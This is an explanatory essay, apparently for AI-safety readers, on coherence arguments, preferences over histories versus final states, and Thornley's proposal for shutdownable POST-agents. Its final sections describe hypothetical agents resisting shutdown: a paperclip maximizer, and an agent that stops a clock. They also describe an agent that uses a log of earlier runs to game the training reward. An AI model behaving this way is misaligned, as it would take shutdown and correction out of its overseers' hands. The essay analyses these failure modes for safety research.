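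Breuer's theorem rules out distinguishing all states of the whole from one another, but it doesn't rule out learning a particular fact. The agent can find out whether the lamp was lit from the heat bit alone, which a thermometer with one bit of memory could record. The theorem is a greater obstacle in the case of the musician who may have skipped a bar, if the only remaining trace is in the motion of all the air in the hall. It would also stop anyone from checking states against an arbitrary ranking of microstates, because some microstates with different ranks would look the same to them.

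An observer's prior knowledge also affects which states it can tell apart. If the observer made of ten bits knew that the extra bit always matched its own first bit, only 1,024 states of the world would be possible, and it could tell them all apart. In *The View from Within*, Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026) study how much such knowledge helps observers in a simple deterministic world of classical particles. Their observers are physical systems that learn about an object by interacting with it, so that some feature of the observer afterwards matches some feature of the object.

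An observer in this world can face limits even if its record is its own complete physical state. If it has only partial information about the starting state of whatever it uses to measure, it can learn at most half of an object's variables. For a single particle, that could mean its position but not its momentum. The limits are generally stricter for predicting an object's future state than for learning its past state. Here too, a record is useless without background knowledge, in this case of how the interaction worked and which starting states were possible.

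The observer also can't produce the missing information for itself. Gonda and colleagues prove that no process allowed in their world can make a starting state more informative. An earlier study of the same world, *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws* (2024), notes that an observer can't set its own momentum to a chosen value before measuring something, because it can't know its momentum beforehand. The particles in both studies follow unusually simple laws, so the exact limit of one half may not apply elsewhere.

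### A computer that runs the world backwards

Laplace's intellect could work out the past because Laplace gave it all the data and placed no limits on its calculations. A real computer would have to collect and store the data, and collecting data changes the world. A computer that occupies some of a world's N bits also can't hold a separate copy of all N, since the copy would have to include the computer and the copy itself.

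Ebtekar notes that under a deterministic law, any later state can be computed from the initial state, the law and the number of steps. If the universe began in a state with a short description, its present microstate therefore has a short description too, however disordered it looks. In principle, a small computer could then store the whole of history in compressed form.

This still wouldn't let an agent infer the past from the present. Someone would first have to discover the initial state, and the computer would then calculate forwards from it without needing the present microstate. The computer would also have to reproduce everything that has happened since, including events in its own circuits, while running on a small part of the world it was reproducing. In general, there is no reason to expect a shortcut. The matching ranking may still exist, but no agent inside the world could use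 it in full.

### What people have preferences about

Some theories of preference avoid this difficulty by starting from what the agent can think about. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey treated preferences as rankings of propositions, such as "it will rain tomorrow" or "I built this house". The desirability of a proposition is roughly how welcome the news would be that it is true. If X₁, X₂ and so on are the different ways in which X could be true, then

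V(X) = P(X₁ | X) V(X₁) + P(X₂ | X) V(X₂) + …,

where P(X₁ | X) is the probability of X₁ given that X is true. Suppose the homeowner values having built a house that still stands at 10 and having built one that has fallen down at 2. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that a house she built would still stand, the desirability of "I built a house" is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2.

Jeffrey's theory doesn't need a list of complete physical worlds. It rests on a theorem by the mathematician Ethan Bolker, which covers agents whose propositions can always be divided into more detailed ones. The theory also treats propositions about the past and the present alike, so an agent can rank "the lamp was lit" against "the room is warm" directly.

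Jeffrey's theory can also be used to measure how much doubt about the laws makes the two kinds of preference differ. Suppose an agent cares only about whether the lamp was lit, so that V(lamp was lit) = 1 and V(lamp was not lit) = 0, and thinks each equally likely. It is 90% confident in a law under which the heat bit is now 1 if the lamp was lit and 0 if it was not, and gives a 10% chance to a law under which these values are reversed. Learning that the heat bit is 1 would make the agent 90% confident that the lamp was lit, so V(heat bit is 1) = 0.9, which is 0.1 less than V(lamp was lit). If the agent were certain of the first law, both propositions would have a desirability of 1, and the theory would not distinguish between them.

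Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, used Jeffrey's approach in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) to argue that a rational agent needs only coherent expectations about the events it can consider, not a computable utility function whose inputs are complete physical configurations of the universe. In one of his examples, an agent wants somebody to press a button at some time, no matter when. However long nobody has pressed it, somebody still might, so no finite amount of information about an endless history can establish that nobody ever will. No algorithm can therefore compute the utility of every complete history, but the agent can easily compare actions by how likely each one makes a button press.

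Demski's argument applies equally to utility functions over microstates and over complete histories, so it doesn't favor preferences over histories. It does remove the assumption that a preference must really be defined over one or the other, with the agent's everyday concepts as a rough summary.

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, similarly argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that human values depend on latent variables in our models of the world. A latent variable is something a model uses to explain observations but nobody observes directly, such as another person's happiness. We want the other person to be happy, so merely raising our estimate of their happiness wouldn't give us what we want.

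In the same way, the homeowner infers who laid the bricks from trowel marks and memories, and her wish is about who laid them. But Wentworth also points out that a variable in someone's model may not correspond to anything in the world, which is a problem for state preferences and history preferences alike. An eighteenth-century chemist might have wanted a sample to have lost all its phlogiston, a substance that chemists then believed burning released. Phlogiston doesn't exist, so there is no straightforward way to say which histories or microstates would satisfy the chemist. The homeowner's wish is safer, but it still depends on the world containing something close enough to what she means by laying bricks.

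### Who chooses the macrostates?

The obvious objection to the test for macrostates is that its result depends on c. If the observer of the lamp buys a thermometer, "dark and warm" and "dark and cold" become separate macrostates. In a room that started cold, the wish for the lamp to have been lit then passes the test. If macrostates are as fine as microstates, every history preference passes under a one-to-one law. If there is only one macrostate, only complete indifference passes. Whether someone has an irreducible history preference therefore seems to depend on who describes them.

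Ngo raises a version of this problem in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*. The claim that capable agents look coherent is substantive only if we group outcomes by the features that humans consider important, and then leave out any that are spread over time. Ngo thinks it is better to replace the formal notion of coherence with an openly subjective one.

One reply is that the agent itself fixes the grouping, because what it can perceive and remember is a physical fact that no theorist has to choose. In the toy world of Gonda and colleagues, the description of an observer includes which differences in its own state count as differences in its record. This makes the test objective, but the result still changes when the agent buys a thermometer, even though what the agent wants stays the same. The test is therefore best read as checking whether the states an agent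 can distinguish are enough to express its wish, and it doesn't determine what the wish is about.

Physicists face the same objection, because the entropy of a gas also depends on how they group microstates. Ebtekar replies that groupings with short descriptions give nearly the same entropy. Specifying a macrostate by its temperature, pressure and chemical composition takes around a thousand bits, whereas the entropy of an everyday object exceeds 10²³ bits.

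This reply is convincing for entropy but not for preferences. Two simple groupings could differ only in whether they record who laid the bricks. That difference changes the entropy by about one bit, which is negligible in physics, but it determines whether the homeowner's wish passes the test. Choosing states by how well they predict the future wouldn't help her either, because it would merge any two pasts that lead to the same future.

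Jeffrey's theory offers a better reply, because it needs no macrostates. The homeowner's wish differs from a wish about the present if she values "I laid the bricks" differently from every proposition about the present that she can understand. That depends on her own beliefs and concepts. But this makes the distinction a matter of degree. If she had a perfect video of the building work and no doubts about it, "I laid the bricks" and "this video shows me laying them" would be equally welcome news. She would then have to imagine that the video was a fake to find out which of the two she cared about.

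## What the equivalence does to coherence arguments

The homeowner can ask herself how she would feel about a fake video, but someone studying an agent from outside usually has only its choices to go on. Coherence arguments are supposed to work from those choices. The arguments need the same outcome to be available in more than one situation, as when someone refuses an ice cream and then accepts what counts as the same offer. Under the equivalence claim, final microstates differ wherever the histories that the agent cares about differ, so treating states as outcomes no longer guarantees that any outcome will be available more than once.

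*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, states the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem for any finite set of outcomes and gives the set of all trajectories as its example. A theorem specifically about states has to include them in its assumptions.

### A theorem about final states

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, which Wentworth and David Lorell published in 2024, does this. At each time step, the agent sees the complete state and chooses an action, and the two together determine the next state. A policy specifies an action for every state and time. Only the state at the final time T has value.

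Wentworth and Lorell prove that some policies in such worlds are optimal only if all final states have the same value. These are exactly the policies whose choices contradict one another in a way that links every final state to every other.

The proof works backwards from the end. The value of a state s at time t is the value of the best final state the agent can still reach from it:

V(s, t) = the largest V(s′, t + 1) among the states s′ that can follow s.

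An optimal policy always moves to a state with the highest available value. Suppose that states P and Q can each lead to either A or B, and that the policy moves to A from P but to B from Q. The first choice requires A to be worth at least as much as B, and the second requires the reverse, so A and B must have equal value. If the policy goes on from A to the final state X, and from B to the final state Y, then X and Y must have equal value too. Another pair of conflicting choices may link Y to Z. If such links connect all the final states, the policy can be optimal only when those states all have the same value. If the links leave two or more separate groups, ranking the groups in an order that fits the policy's choices gives non-uniform values for which the policy is optimal.

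The argument needs both P and Q because a policy makes only one choice at P at a given time, and a single choice can't contradict itself.

Contradictions can also form a loop, as they do for the circular traveller. Suppose taxis are free, and on the last step the traveller can either stay put or ride to the next city. A traveller who would ride on from every city must value San Jose at least as much as San Francisco, Berkeley at least as much as San Jose, and San Francisco at least as much as Berkeley, so all three must be equally good. Wentworth and Lorell stress that their theorem needs no trades, adversaries or money pumps. Their example is a policy of never moving in a world where every state is reachable from every other. Each state would have to be at least as good as every other, so the policy is optimal only if all of them are equally good.

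Excluding uniform values is necessary because complete indifference makes any behaviour optimal, as Ngo also pointed out. But this rules out very little behaviour. A policy can contradict itself about all but one of a million final states and still be optimal for some non-uniform values, provided nothing links the remaining state to the others.

### Two doors and two prize rooms

In the comments under *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, one reader gave the example of a small building. A visitor enters by the front door or the side door, and can reach prize room A or prize room B from either. The visitor likes walking straight ahead, which leads to room A from the front door and to room B from the side door. Suppose the visitor's policy is also to use the front door.

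If the final state is only the room, the policy fails, because its choice at the front door requires A to be worth at least as much as B, and its choice at the side door requires the reverse. But if a guestbook in each room shows which door the visitor used, there are four final states, and each can be valued at minus the number of steps at which its route departs from the policy.

| Route | Final state without a guestbook | Departures from the policy | Value with a guestbook |
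|---|---|---|---|
| Front door, room A | A | 0 | 0 |
| Front door, room B | B | 1 | −1 |
| Side door, room A | A | 2 | −2 |
| Side door, room B | B | 1 | −1 |

With these values, the policy is optimal everywhere. It leads to the best of the four final states, and even a visitor who comes in by the side door does better in room B than in room A.

The visitor has two options at the entrance and two at each door, so there are eight possible policies. Without the guestbook, only the four policies that lead to the same room from both doors are optimal for some non-uniform values. With the guestbook, all eight are. The reader who proposed the example concluded that paths never merge if states contain their own history, and the person who replied agreed.

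### Every policy becomes optimal

The same method works in any world of this kind. The general argument is short, though neither the post nor its comments contain it.

Suppose each state records its past, so that no two states share a successor. If we draw an arrow from each state to every state that can follow it, no two arrows end at the same place. The drawing is then what mathematicians call a forest, a set of trees in which paths divide but never rejoin. Exactly one path leads to each final state x. Take any policy, and let d(x) be the number of steps on that path where the next state is not the one the policy would have moved to. Now define

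V(x) = −d(x).

Only one path leads to any given state at any given time, so the agent's next actions can't change how many times it has already departed from the policy. Following the policy from then on adds no departures, and doing anything else adds at least one. The policy is therefore optimal from every state, including states that following it would never reach.

These values are also non-uniform whenever the agent has a choice. If some state has two possible successors, an agent that departs from the policy there and then follows it to the end reaches a final state worth exactly 1 less than if it had followed the policy throughout. The theorem is still true, but it no longer rules out any policy, unless the agent never has a choice. V is Shah's utility function over histories, lowered by a constant and assigned to final states.

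Observing the agent in more situations wouldn't help, because the construction covers the whole policy. The result depends on whether two situations ever offer the same outcome. Requiring that they never do is stronger than requiring each action to be a one-to-one function, which was not enough for the Rubik's cube without a notebook.

In the comments, Byrnes pointed out a special case. If the agent always starts in the same place and the graph is a tree, any path it takes is the best way to reach the state where that path ends. The reply called this "technically correct". Byrnes considers it unimportant because in the real world, many paths lead to the same state, as far as anyone can measure.

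The reply added that the theorem assumes an agent that sees the complete state, which no real agent does. Wentworth and Lorell admit that uncertainty about the current state breaks their proof. Ngo also points out that if an agent acts on its beliefs about a hidden state, an observer has to guess those beliefs, and some strange set of starting beliefs will justify any finite run of behaviour. So if microstates record the past, the theorem would have no content for an agent that could see them, and it doesn't apply to an agent that can't. It does have content when the agent can see the state and different histories can lead to that state.

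Contradictory choices can be informative even when histories don't merge perfectly. Suppose that a visitor who came in by the front door values prize A at $1,000 and prize B at $400, and that using the side door instead changes the value of either prize by at most δ. After entering by the side door, the visitor values A at $1,000 − δ or more and B at $400 + δ or less. If the visitor then chooses B over A, 400 + δ must be at least 1,000 − δ, so δ must be at least $300. An observer who knows that nobody cares that much about doors can conclude that the visitor has made a mistake, but the theorem doesn't provide that knowledge.

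### Differences that nobody would care about

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed a general way to supply it in the comments under *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*. Dai puts two possible histories in the same set if no optimization process in our part of the universe is likely to distinguish between them, and counts each set as one outcome. An optimization process could be a person, a company, natural selection or a training program.

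Dai's example is an agent that twitches according to some random sequence R. Nobody is likely to care whether it follows R or another random sequence, so both histories belong to the same outcome. No utility function over these outcomes can give the highest value only to histories in which the agent follows R. Grouping histories this way also removes the problem posed by one-to-one laws, since two histories that differ only in the final motion of the air would normally count as the same outcome.

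Shah had already answered arguments of this type, wholeheartedly agreeing that nobody would build an agent with a really weird utility function but saying this is an empirical fact about people, or about whatever processes build agents. Ngo agreed and added that anyone who argues from such facts about goals gains little from coherence arguments. Dai replied that the grouping still gives a reasonable reading of Yudkowsky's claim that sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent, but was unsure what larger conclusion the claim was meant to support.

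Shah and Ngo are right about where the premise comes from, but once someone has supplied it, a coherence argument can still help us predict behavior. Suppose a delivery company trains a program to plan routes and cares only about parcels, time and fuel. We can then predict that training will tend to remove circular trips that deliver nothing, even if nobody thought to look for them. This prediction depends on both what the company cares about and the argument that optimization removes waste. In the comments under *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth says he used to argue similarly that people will train AI systems to use certain resources efficiently because people care about those resources and can easily measure their use.

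The circular traveller remains coherent under Dai's grouping, contrary to the original verdict. Plenty of people enjoy a round trip, so some optimization process is likely to distinguish a day spent travelling from a day spent at home. The two histories therefore remain different outcomes.

### Effects far away

Wentworth now prefers a different answer. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, he and Lorell argue that the question is always whether a system maximizes utility over something specific, not whether it maximizes some utility function over anything at all. Their theorem is about utility over the final state, which the agent has to influence ahead of time. It also matters that earlier steps carry no rewards, because otherwise someone could make any policy optimal by choosing large enough rewards for those steps.

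They compare this to an electric field. If we can place charges wherever we like, we can produce any field. But in a region without charges, the field has to obey strict equations, and we can check whether it does without knowing where the charges are. Similarly, an agent's behaviour has to satisfy strict conditions while nothing it values directly is happening. Wentworth expects a system that makes and carries out long-term plans to behave approximately as if it maximized utility over distant things. A system that doesn't will usually look as if it cares mainly about details close to itself.

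A commenter objected that the route to an outcome nearly always makes some difference to the final state, so most preferences can count as preferences about the future. Wentworth had answered a related worry by saying that the argument needs only a notion of space and time, not a list of valuable resources. That answer isn't enough to meet the objection, because the values V(x) = −d(x) apply only to final states, yet in a forest they make every policy optimal, however distant the final time is. If the guestbook lasts a century, the visitor's liking for straight lines can count as a preference about what the book will contain in a hundred years.

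Distance in time does help if we describe the distant state coarsely. Readable records decay, so the longer the delay, the more histories tend to lead to the same readable state. A policy that aims at some large-scale feature of the world in a century therefore faces many situations that offer the same outcomes, and its choices in them can conflict. This holds only if the agent's goal concerns such features, and carefully maintained records would weaken the effect.

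Another proposal is to exclude utility functions that take too long to describe, but a simple policy such as constant twitching gives a utility function over histories that is nearly as simple.

### Whether events during the plan count

Byrnes would rather argue about the content of an agent's preferences from the start. In the same comments, he suggests replacing claims about utility maximizers with the claim that systems acting on preferences about the distant future are dangerous. People could then discuss whether anyone is likely to build such systems.

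In *Foom and Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) defines a purely consequentialist agent as one that chooses between courses of action only by the expected state of the world after they are finished, typically long after. An impure one can also give weight to what happens along the way. Byrnes thinks very capable AI systems will have some preferences about such future states, but could have other preferences too. He repeats his objection that Yudkowsky's coherence argument assumes pure consequentialism.

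Byrnes considers three other reasons to expect pure consequentialism. The first is that agents with other preferences might lose out to pure consequentialists. He replies that an AI could be capable enough to prevent any rival from appearing while still caring about other things, much as the mathematician John von Neumann was extremely capable without being a pure consequentialist. The second is that as an AI reflects on its preferences, its concern for future results might overwhelm the others. Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong or overstated, but he isn't certain. The third is that training might favour systems that care only about obtaining a high reward. He takes this seriously for the reward functions now in common use, and hopes that other types would avoid it. These three reasons concern competition, psychology and engineering, and none depends on whether the present microstate encodes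 the past.

The commenters disputed what utility functions range over. One denied that Yudkowsky assumes preferences are only about the future. The examples in Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* usually state or imply what the agent cares about. A character in a hospital example cares only about the number of lives saved. Yudkowsky also says there that it isn't mathematically improper to value a feeling of certainty while making a decision. On this reading, a coherence argument starts only after other evidence has narrowed down the agent's goals. For people, that evidence includes introspection and what they say they want. For an advanced AI, it is mainly that the system is useful at certain tasks and can overcome a wide range of obstacles.

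A second commenter went further and said that, for Yudkowsky, utility had always been a function of whole trajectories of the universe, not of future states. This commenter accepted that an AI could in principle have the preferences Byrnes wants, but asked him to write down the utility function, since it might be so complex that no AI would be likely to learn it. Byrnes answered that any preference can be put into a utility function, and that doing so is empty formalism unless someone limits what the function can depend on. He added a note to the essay saying he might have misread Yudkowsky. He guessed that Yudkowsky would answer correctly if asked directly, but hadn't applied the point to the rest of his thinking about AI.

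Byrnes and the commenters therefore agreed that the implications of coherence arguments depend largely on the choice of domain. The equivalence claim makes that choice less important than it seemed in the dispute. Under a suitable one-to-one law, moving from trajectories to future microstates excludes no preferences, and only a coarser description of the future would exclude any.

The first commenter also proposed testing a preference by whether an agent would build it into a successor. An AI that objects to committing murder itself might build another AI without that objection, while an AI that wants more people to be alive would want its successor to want this too. Byrnes replied with the example of an AI that wants a certain person to hold power continuously. This AI has a reason to pass its wish on, even though the wish isn't only about the distant future. The commenter would still call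 the wish consequentialist, because the agent chooses its actions mainly for their consequences. The two disagree mostly about the word "consequentialist", and both would predict that such an agent tries to preserve its goal.

Byrnes's distinction is about the standard an agent uses to compare plans, whereas Wentworth and Lorell say that coherence is about revealed preferences, the ones an agent's actions show. They add that an agent with another kind of preference usually has revealed preferences too, and that the two may differ. In a forest, though, revealed preferences can't show whether an agent cares about events during the plan, so an observer would have to look at how the agent chooses.

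### Giving up formal coherence

Because of these problems, Ngo prefers Shah's notion of goal-directedness to formal coherence. Goal-directedness is openly subjective and doesn't exclude goals that people really have. The formal claim would need a human grouping of outcomes, plus vague conditions on an agent's starting beliefs and on how often it may be indifferent. Ngo argues that the theorems no longer support a claim with so many vague terms.

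This is reasonable for predictions about an unknown agent with unknown goals, but it gives up more than necessary when somebody can say which outcomes matter. If the visitor cares only about the prizes, the toy theorem shows exactly which four of the eight policies are mistaken, which a loose notion of goal-directedness couldn't do.

The environment may sometimes determine which outcomes matter. *Math for AI safety* suggests that competition could, over time, select for agents that are well modelled as maximizing an objective, even if nobody designed them that way. For instance, a market selects trading programs by how much money they make, not by the order in which they checked the prices. *Math for AI safety* also notes that the classical picture has a serious drawback because it assumes unlimited computing power. An agent that makes 30 yes-or-no decisions has more than a billion possible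 trajectories and can't consider them one at a time. This is another reason to expect real agents to group histories together, though it doesn't show which groups they will use.

### Shutdown and the clock

Engineers could also use conditions on preferences as a design target, without assuming that every capable agent will satisfy them. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes to train AI agents so that they don't resist being shut down. A POST-agent ("preferences only between same-length trajectories") has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths, where length is the number of steps before shutdown. Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

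Suppose such an agent wants to make paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip in the first step and has a 10% chance of surviving to make two more. If it resists, it makes none in the first step but has a 90% chance of surviving to make two. The expected totals are

- allowing shutdown: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2
- resisting shutdown: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

An agent that maximized the expected number of paperclips would resist. The POST-agent instead compares the options separately for each length of time it might run. If it runs for one step, allowing shutdown gives one paperclip and resisting gives none. If it runs for two, allowing shutdown gives three and resisting gives two. Allowing shutdown is better in both cases. Thornley proves that the agent will always allow shutdown under some further conditions, which we can expect competent agents to meet. In general, the agent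 never gives anything up to shift probability between lengths.

These preferences are incomplete, so the agent has to make a plan and stick to it to avoid money pumps. Some philosophers, such as Gustafsson, consider this irrational. Thornley replies that an engineer only needs to know that the agent can do it.

A trajectory's length is a fact about its history. Thornley doesn't ask whether the proposal would change if the final state contained a clock, but his definitions are precise enough for a reader to work out the answer.

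Without a clock or some other trace of elapsed time in the final state, preferences between final states can't express the proposal. Suppose trajectory A ends with five paperclips after one step, B with five after three steps, and C with six after one step. The agent prefers C to A but has no preference between C and B. If the final state shows only the number of paperclips, A and B end in the same state, so the agent would have to both prefer six paperclips to five and lack that preference.

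A reliable clock that counts the steps removes this conflict. The agent then has no preference between final states with different clock readings, and it ranks those with the same reading by their number of paperclips. Renaming trajectories as final states keeps every preference and every lack of preference, so the agent behaves as before and Thornley's proofs still hold. If the complete microstate fixes the past, it also fixes the trajectory's length, so the proposal doesn't change.

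An agent whose preferences depend on a clock's reading can gain a reason to resist shutdown if it can stop the clock. Suppose the agent could allow shutdown after one step, with one paperclip made and the clock reading 1. Or it could stop the clock at 1, block the shutdown and finish the second step with two paperclips. The agent has no preference between these outcomes if it goes by their actual lengths, which are one step and two steps. But if it goes by the clock, both have the same length, so it prefers the one with two paperclips.

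Memory of earlier runs causes a different problem during training. Thornley's method gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, and hides from it which lengths it chose before. The agent then does best by choosing at random. Thornley cites experiments in which the method worked well on simple agents. An agent that kept a log of its earlier runs could instead alternate between short and long trajectories. It would get the full reward, but its choices would be predictable from the log, so it would not have learned the random choice that the proposal requires.
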